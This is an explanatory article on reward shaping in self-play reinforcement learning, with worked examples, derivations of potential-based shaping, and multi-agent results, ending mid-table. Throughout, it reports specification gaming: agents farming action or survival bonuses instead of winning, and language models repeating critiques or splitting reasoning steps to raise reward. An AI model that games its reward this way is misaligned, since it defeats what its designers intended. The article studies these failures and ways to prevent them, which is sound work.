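# How reward shaping and bonuses for acting change what a self-play agent learns to do

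## What does a self-play agent learn from, and why do designers pay it to act?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to increase them. In self-play, the environment includes an opponent that is a current or past copy of the agent. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, credit self-play with strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and video games.

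The obvious reward for a self-play agent is the result of the game. But an agent that learns from results alone can improve very slowly or settle into doing nothing, so designers often add rewards for attacking or penalties for waiting, or remove the option to wait. Adding such rewards and penalties is usually called "reward shaping". Training then maximises the total reward, and the policy that earns the most is sometimes not the one that wins.

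### A small game

We can illustrate the definitions with an invented fencing game. Two fencers take turns, each choosing to wait, lunge or recover. A lunge hits one time in four, and a hit wins. After a miss, the fencer is off balance and must recover on its next turn, or it falls over and loses. Recovering while steady has no effect. If nobody has won after twenty turns each, the game is a draw.

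The state is everything about the current position that affects what can happen next. In this game, that means whose turn it is, how many turns remain, and whether either fencer is off balance. An action is one of the three moves. A policy is the rule for picking an action, and it gives each action *a* in each state *s* a probability π(*a*|*s*). The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. Here it is 0 until the end, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. A reward that depends only on the result is called an outcome reward.

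What training maximises is the return, the sum of the rewards over a game. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, writes it as

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 to 1 that shrinks a reward for each step it lies in the future. Count a fencer's own turns as the steps and set γ to 0.9. A win on the first turn is then worth 1, a win on the third 0.81, and a win on the nineteenth about 0.15.

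The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards. Suppose the opponent always waits. A fencer that lunges whenever it is steady and recovers whenever it is off balance can lunge up to ten times in its twenty turns, so it wins with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. Under this policy, the value of the opening position is 0.94 without discounting (γ = 1) and 0.63 with γ = 0.9.

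### The second player

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain always equals the other's loss, as with +1 and −1. No policy is simply "best" in such a game, because how well it does depends on the opponent. A best response is a policy that does as well as possible against one given opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with *u*ᵢ for player *i*'s payoff and −*i* for everybody else,

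*u*ᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every alternative policy πᵢ.

In the fencing game, it is an equilibrium for both fencers to lunge when steady and recover when off balance. A fencer cannot safely lunge two turns in a row, so no other policy gets its lunges in sooner. Two fencers that always wait are not in equilibrium, since either could switch to lunging and win 94% of its games. If both still end up waiting after training, the cause is the training rather than the game.

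Self-play searches for an equilibrium by letting the agent improve against itself. In the simplest version, one network picks the moves for both sides, and after each batch of games the algorithm raises the probability of moves that led to better results than expected. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a proof that self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. With hidden information, it may cycle through strategies instead, like a rock-paper-scissors player who always counters the opponent's last habit and so moves from paper to scissors to rock and back to paper.

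The usual remedy is to train against past copies of the agent. Fictitious self-play uses an even mixture of all earlier policies, which breaks the cycles but means many games are against weak opponents (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). Prioritised versions choose old copies according to how often the agent beats them. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated bodies to wrestle and race, and found that random old opponents worked much better than the latest one. When agents trained against the latest opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Cycling and imbalance do not always occur, though. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained against only the current copy, and their agent reached first place on the public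 ladder of Generals.io, an online war game with hidden information.

### Why outcome rewards are hard to learn from

A new agent moves more or less at random, and so seldom wins. Bansal and colleagues call the chance of winning this way "minuscule" in most of their games. A simulated penalty-taker, for example, gets no positive reward until it reaches the ball and sends it past a defender into the goal. In Generals.io, a player wins by capturing the enemy base, which starts at least 17 steps away. A random policy does this so rarely that Straka and colleagues had to begin training with the bases two to six cells apart. *FightLadder* (2024), a benchmark built on video fighting games, reports that its baseline algorithms could not learn to play well from rewards of +1 and −1 alone.

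Self-play games of Generals.io last about 730 turns on average and yield a single number at the end, which the algorithm has to spread over all the earlier moves. Much of that credit goes to moves that didn't cause the result. When two fencers pick their moves at random, about six games in ten end because one of them falls over, and the reward reinforces whatever the winner happened to be doing. Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2019), in *Action Guidance with MCTS for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem in Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs that explode ten steps later. They call the reward for winning deceptive when the opponent has blown itself up, which happens quite often.

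Two weak copies can also settle into doing nothing. A beginner at fencing recovers from a miss one time in three, by luck. Each lunge therefore wins with probability 1/4, ends in a fall with probability 1/2, and otherwise changes nothing, for an average of −0.25. Waiting against another waiting fencer scores 0, so the algorithm makes lunging rarer. Lunging would average above 0 if the fencer recovered more than two times in three, but a fencer that never lunges gets no practice at recovering. Once both copies stop lunging, every game returns 0 to both sides, so the algorithm has no difference in results to learn from.

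Agents learning to play Pommerman can fall into this trap and stop using bombs. In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated that an agent moving at random after laying a bomb is killed by it about 40% of the time from a typical starting position. In a narrow corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible move sequences is safe. A player may need eight bombs to dig its way to an enemy, and a random player has less than a 2% chance of surviving them all. In *Continual Match Based Training in Pommerman*, Peng, Pang and colleagues (2018), who trained agents against one another, describe the result as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, in which the agent never uses the bomb. Learning can also fail without self-play, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the learner faced opponents that stood still and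 did not succeed in 5,000 rounds of 80 games. But self-play removes one way out, because an opponent that has also stopped bombing puts no pressure on the agent to change.

### What designers add

The textbook position is that designers should leave the reward alone. The reward says what to achieve and not how, so a chess agent should get it for winning and never for taking pieces, or it might find a way to take pieces and lose. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, hints about good play belong in the agent's starting policy or its starting estimates of value. Practice is looser, and the usual additions are these:

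- A shaping reward is any reward added to speed up learning. In µRTS, a stripped-down strategy game, Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *Action Guidance*, paid an agent +1 for each resource it harvested.
- An action bonus is a shaping reward for a kind of action, whatever comes of it. The same agent got +1 for every valid attack it ordered, in a game where winning paid +5.
- A step cost is a small charge for every step that passes, such as −1 per step until a robot escapes from a maze. A close relative is a win that loses worth with time: one of the rewards in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) slides from +1 for an instant win to 0 at the time limit.
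- A forced or forbidden move changes what the agent may do and leaves the reward as it was. The Stratego agent in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) may not keep shuffling a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, a habit that had turned winnable games into draws. A fencing rule that a lunge must follow every second wait would force a move.
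- A draw penalty makes a draw worse than 0. In the sumo game of Bansal and colleagues a draw costs both wrestlers 1,000 points, exactly as much as a loss.

Some bonuses for acting are temporary. In *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman* (2024), a reward that encourages agents to lay bombs shrinks to zero as training proceeds. Other bonuses come with rules to prevent exploitation. *Spherical Latent Motion Prior for Physics-Based Simulated Humanoid Control* (2026) rewards simulated fighters for each hit in proportion to its force, and has a rule against keeping a fist or foot close to the opponent's body for more than a second. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent reward farming, which means repeating behaviour that collects the reward without bringing the win closer.

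### What it means to corrupt the objective

J(π) is the average outcome return of a policy π against a given opponent, and J′(π) is its average return with the designer's additions to the reward. The additions corrupt the objective if some policy that maximises J′ does not maximise J. When both players are learning, the definition uses equilibrium policies instead of maximising ones. It concerns only the best policies, so an agent can play badly for reasons unrelated to corruption.

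A bonus for acting can make the best policy under the new reward differ from the best policy for the game. Because beginners at fencing fail to recover, a designer might add a reward of 0.1 for each recovery. But the agent also earns this bonus for recovering when it is already steady. Against an opponent that always waits, and without discounting, the best policy is now to recover for seventeen turns, lunge only on the eighteenth, and lunge again on the twentieth if the first lunge misses. This policy lowers the chance of winning from 94% to 44%, and further training brings the agent closer to it. Something similar probably happened in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026), where a squad earned a small reward for retreating. Its scripted opponent also retreated, so the squad collected the reward without any combat. The run shows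 that retreating earned reward, but not that it was the best policy under that reward.

Finding such a policy is a case of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In their boat-racing example, an agent that got a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track went in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for a harmless reward, under which no change of policy that raises the return under the training reward may lower the true return. An added reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still fail this standard, because a change between two worse policies can raise the training return while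 lowering the true return.

An added reward can also leave the best policies unchanged but cause training to stop at a different policy. Potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a score given to each state, provably does not change the best policy in a single-agent task, but it can considerably affect what an agent learns. Straka and colleagues recount that an earlier Generals.io agent with such shaping won 71.9% of its games against a version without it, which had settled on an overly aggressive and exploitable style. In their own comparison, the shaped agents led by 150 points after 24 hours on the Elo scale used for chess ratings, enough to win about 70% of games. After 48 hours the lead had fallen to 90 points, so part of the apparent difference in final policy may be a difference in how fast the agents learn.

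In other cases, the reward is right but the agent hasn't trained enough. The waiting fencers are one example, and the Pommerman agents that avoid bombs under a plain outcome reward are another. In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*, agents on the plain reward took a long time to unlearn moves that let the clock run out against a perfect player. The remedy is more training or better exploration. Changing what counts as success to fix this problem risks making the reward wrong.

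Comparing agents' returns under the reward as written helps distinguish gaming the reward from poor training. The fencer that collects recovery rewards gets a higher return than one that plays to win. The two waiting fencers get 0 each, although either could have averaged 0.94 against the other, so they are not exploiting the reward.

Draws alone are weak evidence of how well an agent plays, because good play sometimes produces them. Tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw between competent players. In *GameSmith* (2026), which trains language models by self-play, draws on one small set of games rose from about 10% to between 25% and 31% as the models learned. Ataraxos, the superhuman Stratego agent of *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), draws against itself far more often than humans draw against one another.

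## How can a small bonus make winning the worse choice?

The fencer that earned 0.1 for each recovery did not lunge until the eighteenth of its twenty turns, although a hit was worth ten times as much as a recovery. A much smaller bonus can also delay the win, because the agent can earn the bonus repeatedly but the reward for winning only once.

### A player one move from victory

Take a game with no time limit in which the designer pays a bonus *b* for every attack. One player is a single attack away from winning, so finishing now earns 1 + *b*. The player could also make a harmless attack, which earns *b* and leaves the position exactly as it was, with the win still there next turn. If it makes harmless attacks forever, its return is

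*b* + γ*b* + γ²*b* + … = *b*/(1 − γ).

Farming the bonus beats finishing when *b*/(1 − γ) is greater than 1 + *b*, which rearranges to

*b* > (1 − γ)/γ.

At γ = 0.99 the threshold is about 0.0101. A bonus of 0.02, a fiftieth of the reward for winning, makes farming worth 2.00 and finishing worth 1.02, so the best policy under this reward never wins the game.

Looking one turn ahead gives the same threshold. Delaying the win by a turn reduces its value by 1 − γ but adds one more bonus, worth γ*b* because it arrives a turn later. If γ*b* is larger than 1 − γ, delaying is better, and the player faces the same choice on the next turn. Making *n* harmless attacks and then finishing earns a weighted average of the two returns above, which cannot exceed the larger one. So at the threshold, the best policy switches directly from finishing at once to never finishing.

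With γ = 1, a later win is worth as much as an earlier one. If the game has a limit of *T* turns and waiting never risks the win, winning on turn *k* earns 1 + *kb*. For any positive *b*, the best policy therefore keeps collecting the bonus and wins on turn *T*. This agent wins every game, so the problem shows up in the length of its games rather than in its win rate.

Most wins can be lost if the agent delays them. Suppose each harmless attack gives the opponent a 5% chance of escaping with a draw. That risk works like a discount factor of 0.95 and, with no other discounting, raises the threshold to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. A bonus of 0.1 still exceeds that. With twenty turns left, farming until the last turn returns 1.66 on average, against 1.10 for finishing at once, but the farming agent wins only 38% of its games instead of all of them.

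### Loops that pay

A harmless attack is a loop of one step. The agent comes back to the position it left, with more reward than it had. Longer loops work in the same way, and an agent can farm whenever it can go round a loop of states whose rewards add up to more than zero and the win is not worth enough to draw it away. (Strictly, a game with a turn limit never returns to the same state, because fewer turns remain. That matters only near the end.)

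Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a minimal example in which an agent moves along a short chain of states towards a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal except the last. A step forward now gives +2 and a step back still gives −1, so an agent that goes forward and back gains 1 point and ends where it started. Under the original reward, the same detour lost 2 points. Without discounting or a time limit, there is no longer a best policy, because one more detour before the goal always adds another point.

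The size of the bonus matters here too. If the designer had added 1 per forward step, the detour would lose a point and going straight to the goal would be best. Discounting can also make the goal the better choice. At γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever is worth about 51, roughly half of what the last step earns. Once γ passes about 0.995, going back and forth is worth more than the last step.

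Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of slides, turns this into a design rule: ignoring discounting, the added rewards around any cycle should sum to zero. *ViStep-RL* (2026), which concerns agents that work through long visual tasks, proves that a reward for progress meets this condition only if it equals the change in some score. The proof defines the score of level *x* as the reward for going from no progress to *x*. Returning from *x* to no progress must then subtract the same amount, and a step between any two levels must add the difference in their scores, or the rewards around some loop through zero progress would not sum to zero. Potential-based shaping uses this form, with an adjustment for discounting.

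An agent can't farm a bonus that it can collect only once. Such a bonus can still be worth a detour, as Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. At γ = 0.99, an immediate one-time bonus of 0.2 is worth delaying a win of 1 by up to 22 steps. The harm is limited to that delay, which is a large improvement on a bonus the agent can keep collecting forever.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and later cases

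Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their early reward function rewarded the agent for approaching the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on about half of each circle, while heading towards the goal, and lost nothing on the other half.

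Andre and Teller's soccer robot became well known through *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). The robot earned a reward for touching the ball. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) recounts that it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate rapidly. Each small movement away and back produced another touch. In Parr's version, the robot never tried to score. Ng and colleagues trace well-known failures of reward shaping to rewards that are not potential-based.

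Neither story, as retold, includes the returns that would show whether farming was the best policy under the reward. Sometimes farming isn't the best policy. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a striker in simulated soccer that earned small rewards for moving to the ball and for dribbling from far out. It ended up standing on the ball and averaged 1.7 goals. A second agent, built to keep searching until its average reward passed a set level, averaged 74 goals and also earned more reward. The first striker had therefore stopped at a local optimum rather than the best policy under that reward.

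*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) reproduces the bicycle's fault under controlled conditions. Agents were trained to cross a small grid divided by a wall or a line of lava with a single opening. Reaching the goal earned at most 1. One version added a bonus for every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. Shuttling between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns up to 0.118 each time round. At γ = 0.99, an agent that shuttles forever earns a discounted total of up to about 2.0, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal.

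None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. Agents without any bonus finished training with success rates of 100% on the wall map and 76% on the lava map. The looping agents collected between 11.0 and 11.5 points of bonus in each episode that ran out of time, whereas walking straight to the goal would have earned about 2 points, including the reward for reaching it, so they were farming the bonus rather than simply failing to learn. Moving back and forth between two cells could earn only about 6.4 points before the 324-step limit, so the agents had presumably found longer circuits that wasted fewer actions on turning.

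Wang and colleagues report a case with almost the same numbers as the example of the player one move from victory. They had a language model write reward functions for a task in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. One function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and training used γ = 0.99. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Turning earned no bonus, so circling was worth somewhat less than the 2.00 in the example. Agents with no added reward succeeded only 2.3% of the time, so the bonus wasted the training more than it ruined a working agent. Revised reward functions reached 97.6% on the same task.

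The loop can also occur in the text a model writes. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a 2026 paper on training models to judge text, a language model earned reward for writing critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training it began to repeat identical critiques, and its reward for critiques rose while its reward for the final result fell. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports a related fault in which models rewarded for correct reasoning steps split simple operations into many small steps. That reward was partly an average over steps, so the extra steps raised it by increasing the share of correct ones. When the designers changed the formula to divide each step's reward by the number of steps, models put whole solutions into a single step.

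### Why a smaller bonus may not be small enough

The usual remedy is to keep reducing the bonus until the bad behaviour goes away. Forbes and colleagues object that this can make the bonus less useful and does not in general guarantee that the best policy stays the same as it was without the bonus. For example, when the player is one move from victory and γ = 0.99, cutting the bonus from 0.04 to 0.02 does not help, because it is still better not to finish. Cutting it to 0.01, just under the threshold, makes finishing the better choice, but only with a return of 1.01 against 1.00. A learning algorithm that estimates returns from noisy games could easily miss a gap of 1%.

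How small a bonus must be to keep winning the better choice depends on the discount factor, γ. Over an endless game, a bonus on every step adds up to a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ) times the bonus, which is 100 times at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 times at γ = 0.999. Delaying the win by one turn reduces its value by a fraction 1 − γ, so this loss gets smaller as γ approaches 1.

| Discount factor γ | Threshold for *b* | Value of farming *b* = 0.01 forever | Value of finishing now |
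|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.111 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 10.00 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit | 1.01 |

Designers of long games have good reason to choose a γ near 1, because it lets the agent learn from a distant win. In a game of 730 turns, the average length in Generals.io self-play, a win at the end is worth less than 0.001 on the first turn at γ = 0.99, but about 0.48 at γ = 0.999. However, a γ near 1 also lets a tiny bonus outweigh a win the agent could reach soon.

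The thresholds in the table assume that the win is one move away, or that every move on the way to it also earns the bonus. Otherwise, the true thresholds are lower. With γ = 0.99, if the player must first make 100 moves that earn nothing, the win is worth 0.37 at the start, and farming becomes the better choice once *b* exceeds about 0.0037. A bonus that looks safe in won positions may therefore still keep the agent from ever reaching one.

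*Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020) describes what looks like this problem in a game about a team sport on roller skates. Agents earned 2 for each point scored. To encourage skating on the walls, the developers added a reward of up to 0.003 for the player with the ball, which increased with the player's height on the wall. The agents learned to maximise their rewards and stopped playing the game. If γ was 0.99, skating at the top of the wall forever was worth 0.3, which is less than a point scored now but more than a single certain point 190 steps away. The developers similarly explain that the agents preferred the more immediate reward.

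### Bonuses for staying alive

Designers also reward agents for lasting longer. Suppose the player one move from victory earns *b* for every turn it takes part in the game, whatever it does. The calculation is the same as for the harmless attack, with waiting in its place. If *b* is above (1 − γ)/γ, the best policy is to wait forever. In *ViStep-RL*'s terms, a reward for the level an agent has reached, given again at every step, fails the loop test because staying put is a loop of one step.

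The best-documented cases come from simulated walking, where an "alive bonus" rewards the agent for each time step on which it has not fallen over. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) used a standard humanoid model with a bonus of 5 per time step, so standing still for the full 1,000 time steps earns nearly 5,000. Their algorithm found policies that stood still, and subtracting the bonus during training solved the problem. They add that Gu and colleagues had earlier set the target score for this task at 2,500, which a humanoid could pass by standing still. *ClipUp* (2020) reports the same behaviour and the same remedy.

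Standing still was not the best policy under that reward, however. Mania and colleagues' best walkers averaged over 11,500 with the bonus included, since a walker that stays upright collects it too. What the bonus changes is the price of a fall. Let standing earn *a* per step, and let walking earn *v* more but end in a fall with probability *p* at each step, after which nothing more is earned. In an endless episode, walking has the higher return only if

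*v* > *a*γ*p*/(1 − γ).

With *a* = 5 and γ = 0.99, an agent that falls once in 100 steps needs to earn about 5 extra per step before walking is worthwhile. One that falls once in 1,000 steps needs only 0.5. A beginner does better standing still, so it gets no practice at walking, much like the fencers that stopped lunging. In Parr's version of the bicycle story, the agent is rewarded for balancing and rides in circles because turning towards the goal risks a fall. Randløv and Alstrøm gave a different cause for the circling, though Parr's is equally plausible.

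Removing the bonus can also make learning worse. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a two-legged walker with alive bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 per step, ten times each, and tested all the policies without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With 0, the agent fell forward, and a basic gait was too hard for it to discover. With 5, it balanced but never stepped forward. Mania and colleagues succeeded without the bonus by using a different learning algorithm, which tries whole policies instead of adding random noise to each action. They suspect that the bonus was there to help agents whose actions are noisy.

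*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes another remedy, from a contest to control a simulated skeleton with an artificial leg. The contest's reward penalized standing still so lightly that agents settled for it. One entrant multiplied this penalty by eight, up to a cap, so that standing still earned slightly less than 0 while moving at the right speed earned 10. Everything else the entrant added to the reward was a penalty, because in trials with positive rewards the agent had pursued those rewards instead of the task.

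Penalties are risky too, because an agent that loses reward on most steps can sometimes lose the least by falling over early. For this reason, *HuMBLE* (2026), a recent system for humanoid movement, still uses a constant survival reward to discourage episodes from ending early and to keep the total reward positive. This is fairly safe in walking, because the agent can do the task well and stay alive at the same time. In a game, however, a player has to give up the survival reward to win, since winning ends the game.

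## Which added rewards leave the best play unchanged?

The bicycle agent rode in circles because it earned reward for approaching the goal and lost none for riding away. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem of 1999 describes a way of rewarding progress that closes this loophole. The designer gives each state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in the score. A step from *s* to *s′* earns

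F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

on top of the ordinary reward, where γ is the discount factor the agent trains with. Whatever potential the designer chooses, every policy that is optimal with this shaping is also optimal without it, and vice versa. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, credits Porteus with an earlier version of the result in 1975.

### Two proofs

The first proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole game. If the game passes through states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, the discounted total is

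[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*ₙ₋₁)].

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later state except the last. The sum collapses to

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

In a game that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a game that ends, the designer can make it zero by giving every final state a potential of 0. The remaining term, −Φ(*s*₀), depends only on where the game starts, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount.

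This proof shows more than the theorem states. If all returns drop by the same amount, the ranking of policies stays the same, and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal. Potential-based shaping also passes the strict test of Skalse and colleagues, because any change of policy that raises the training return raises the true return by the same amount.

The second proof, which Klassen sets out in full, works one move at a time. Let Q(*s*, *a*) be the average return from taking action *a* in state *s* and playing optimally afterwards. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, under which the value of a move is the reward it earns plus the discounted value of the best next move:

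Q(*s*, *a*) = E[R + γ max Q(*s′*, *a′*)]

Here E is the average over the possible next states *s′*, and the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. Now subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, and add and subtract γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets:

Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[R + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))]

The middle terms are the shaping reward F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped game, and its solution is Q(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*). Shaping lowers the value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action does not change.

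The second proof also suggests an ideal potential, the value of each state under optimal play. With that potential, the best action in any state has a shaped value of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. Finding those values exactly would require solving the game, but a rough estimate can help. For a grid where a robot's moves go in a random direction one time in five, Ng and colleagues estimated each state's value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

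### Repairing the chain and the fencer

In Klassen's chain of states, each step lost 1 point except the step into the goal, which earned 100. A bonus of 3 for each earlier forward step made it profitable to go back and forth. To fix this, the designer can give the four states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, give the goal 9 as well, and replace the bonus with the change in potential at each step. Without discounting, a forward step before the goal then earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step earns −1 − 3 = −4, so going forward and back loses 2 points, as it did with no added reward. Walking straight to the goal earns 106 points instead of 97, and the extra 9 is the difference in potential between the start and the goal.

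The same fix works for the fencer that earned 0.1 for each recovery. Its potential is set to 0.1 while it is steady, and 0 while it is off balance or once the game is over. The fencer now loses 0.1 when it misses a lunge, regains 0.1 when it recovers, and gets nothing for recovering while already steady. The shaping rewards add up to −0.1 over a whole game whatever the fencer does, so the fencer gains nothing by putting off its lunges.

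For the same reason, this shaping can't make lunging worthwhile for a beginner that usually falls over. On average, a lunge is still worth 0.25 less than waiting. But the beginner gets credit for a successful recovery immediately instead of at the end of the game, which may help it learn to recover.

### Are all other bonuses harmful?

In the second half of the theorem, Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward of another form may lead to worse policies "unless further assumptions are made" about the task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a proof with only three states. If a bonus is not potential-based, it must somewhere give different totals for two routes to the same place, one direct and one through an extra state. If the detour's total is 0.2 higher, for example, they build a game whose only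 real reward is half that difference, 0.1, for taking the direct route. The direct route is then better by 0.1 without the bonus, but the detour is better by 0.1 with it.

The proof shows that every bonus that is not potential-based changes the best play in some game, but a designer usually has one game in mind, and the bonus may do no harm there. For the player one move from victory, a bonus of 0.005 per attack at γ = 0.99 is not potential-based, yet finishing at once is still the best choice. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, makes a similar point about games whose rules are known. In an endless game, a bonus with the same average for every action in every state does not change the best play, whatever the bonus's form. A designer who uses a bonus that is not potential-based therefore has to check it in the particular game, and a bonus that passes may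 fail if the rules or the discount factor change.

Whether a survival bonus changes the best play can depend on whether the game ends. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a constant reward *c* on every step is the same as shaping with a constant potential of *c*/(γ − 1). For a bonus of 0.02 at γ = 0.99, that potential is −2. In an endless game, the bonus is harmless. If winning ends the game, however, the final state needs a potential of 0, so the winning move should earn an extra reward of 2 for the rise from −2 to 0. This equals what the agent would have collected by surviving forever. With this reward, winning now is worth 3 and waiting forever is worth 2, so the gap is 1, as it was without the bonus. Designers who add a survival bonus normally leave out this final reward, so waiting can become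 the better choice.

### Why a bonus for attacking does not fit

Suppose a player can either make a harmless attack or wait, and both lead to the same next state. A potential assigns scores to states, so the shaping reward is the same for both moves. An action bonus gives *b* for the attack and nothing for waiting, a difference that no potential can produce.

Designers can instead reward what a successful attack achieves. If the potential rises as the opponent loses health, the agent gains reward for an attack that does damage, gets no more for a harmless attack than for waiting, and loses that reward if the opponent heals.

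*Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, 2003) proposes letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state. The shaping reward becomes γΦ(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s*, *a*), where *a′* is the agent's next action. This lowers each action's value by that action's potential, so the action with the highest shaped value may not be the best one. To keep the guarantee, as Forbes and colleagues explain, the agent must add Φ(*s*, *a*) back to its estimates whenever it chooses a move. With a potential of 0.5 for attacking and 0 for waiting, an untrained agent whose estimates are all 0 will start by attacking. As it learns, its estimate for attacking settles 0.5 too low, and the correction cancels the error. The potential therefore influences the agent's early choices but not its final ones, whereas a plain bonus continues to favor the rewarded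 action.

In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward, including a plain action bonus, into a potential that depends on actions. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that this method preserves the best choice only for the first action of a game, and that later actions may be worse than optimal under the original reward. Behboudian and colleagues instead shrink the added reward to zero during training, which restores the original objective but makes the agent do the last part of its learning without help.

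### Shaping as a head start

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains why the guarantee is possible. The proof concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each move, Q-learning shifts one entry towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state.

One such learner starts with a table of zeros and receives the shaping reward. Another receives no shaping, but each of its entries for state *s* starts at Φ(*s*). If both go through the same moves, each move changes their tables by the same amount, because the terms γΦ(*s′*) and −Φ(*s*) reach the first learner through its reward and the second through its table. The second learner's entries for state *s* therefore always exceed the first's by Φ(*s*) for every action. Most learners choose moves by comparing the entries for one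 state, for example by taking the best action and occasionally a random one. Under any such rule, the two learners behave identically.

Potential-based shaping thus gives this kind of learner better or worse starting estimates, and the textbook recommends putting hints about good play in those estimates. When the learner stores its estimates in a small table, Wiewiora advises setting them directly instead of shaping. Shaping may still be useful when a neural network makes the estimates, since it's hard to set a network's outputs for every state in advance.

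In tasks that require reaching a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the time to first reach the goal grow exponentially with the size of the task. Estimates that start too high avoid this in tasks without chance events. Müller and Kudenko show that even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the value of each state under optimal play as its potential. The agent learned quickly when all estimates started at 0, but when they all started at 1 or at −1, it had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps.

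### More than one player

The first proof carries over to games almost unchanged. If every opponent's policy is fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent task. Shaping lowers all of that player's returns by the potential of the starting state, so its best responses, and therefore the Nash equilibria, stay the same. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proves this regardless of how many players receive shaping. Lu and colleagues prove it for games in which every player has its own potential, and their three-state example shows that no other form of shaping has the same guarantee.

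The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium training will reach, or whether it will reach one. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small cooperative game. The first player's opening move takes both players either to a safe state worth 9 or to a risky state. In the risky state, the players earn 10 if they choose the same action and lose 10 if they choose different ones. Choosing the safe state and matching in the risky state are both equilibria, but mismatching is not, because the first player could do better by switching to the safe state.

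| Added reward | Result after training, over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| None | matching about 72% of the time |
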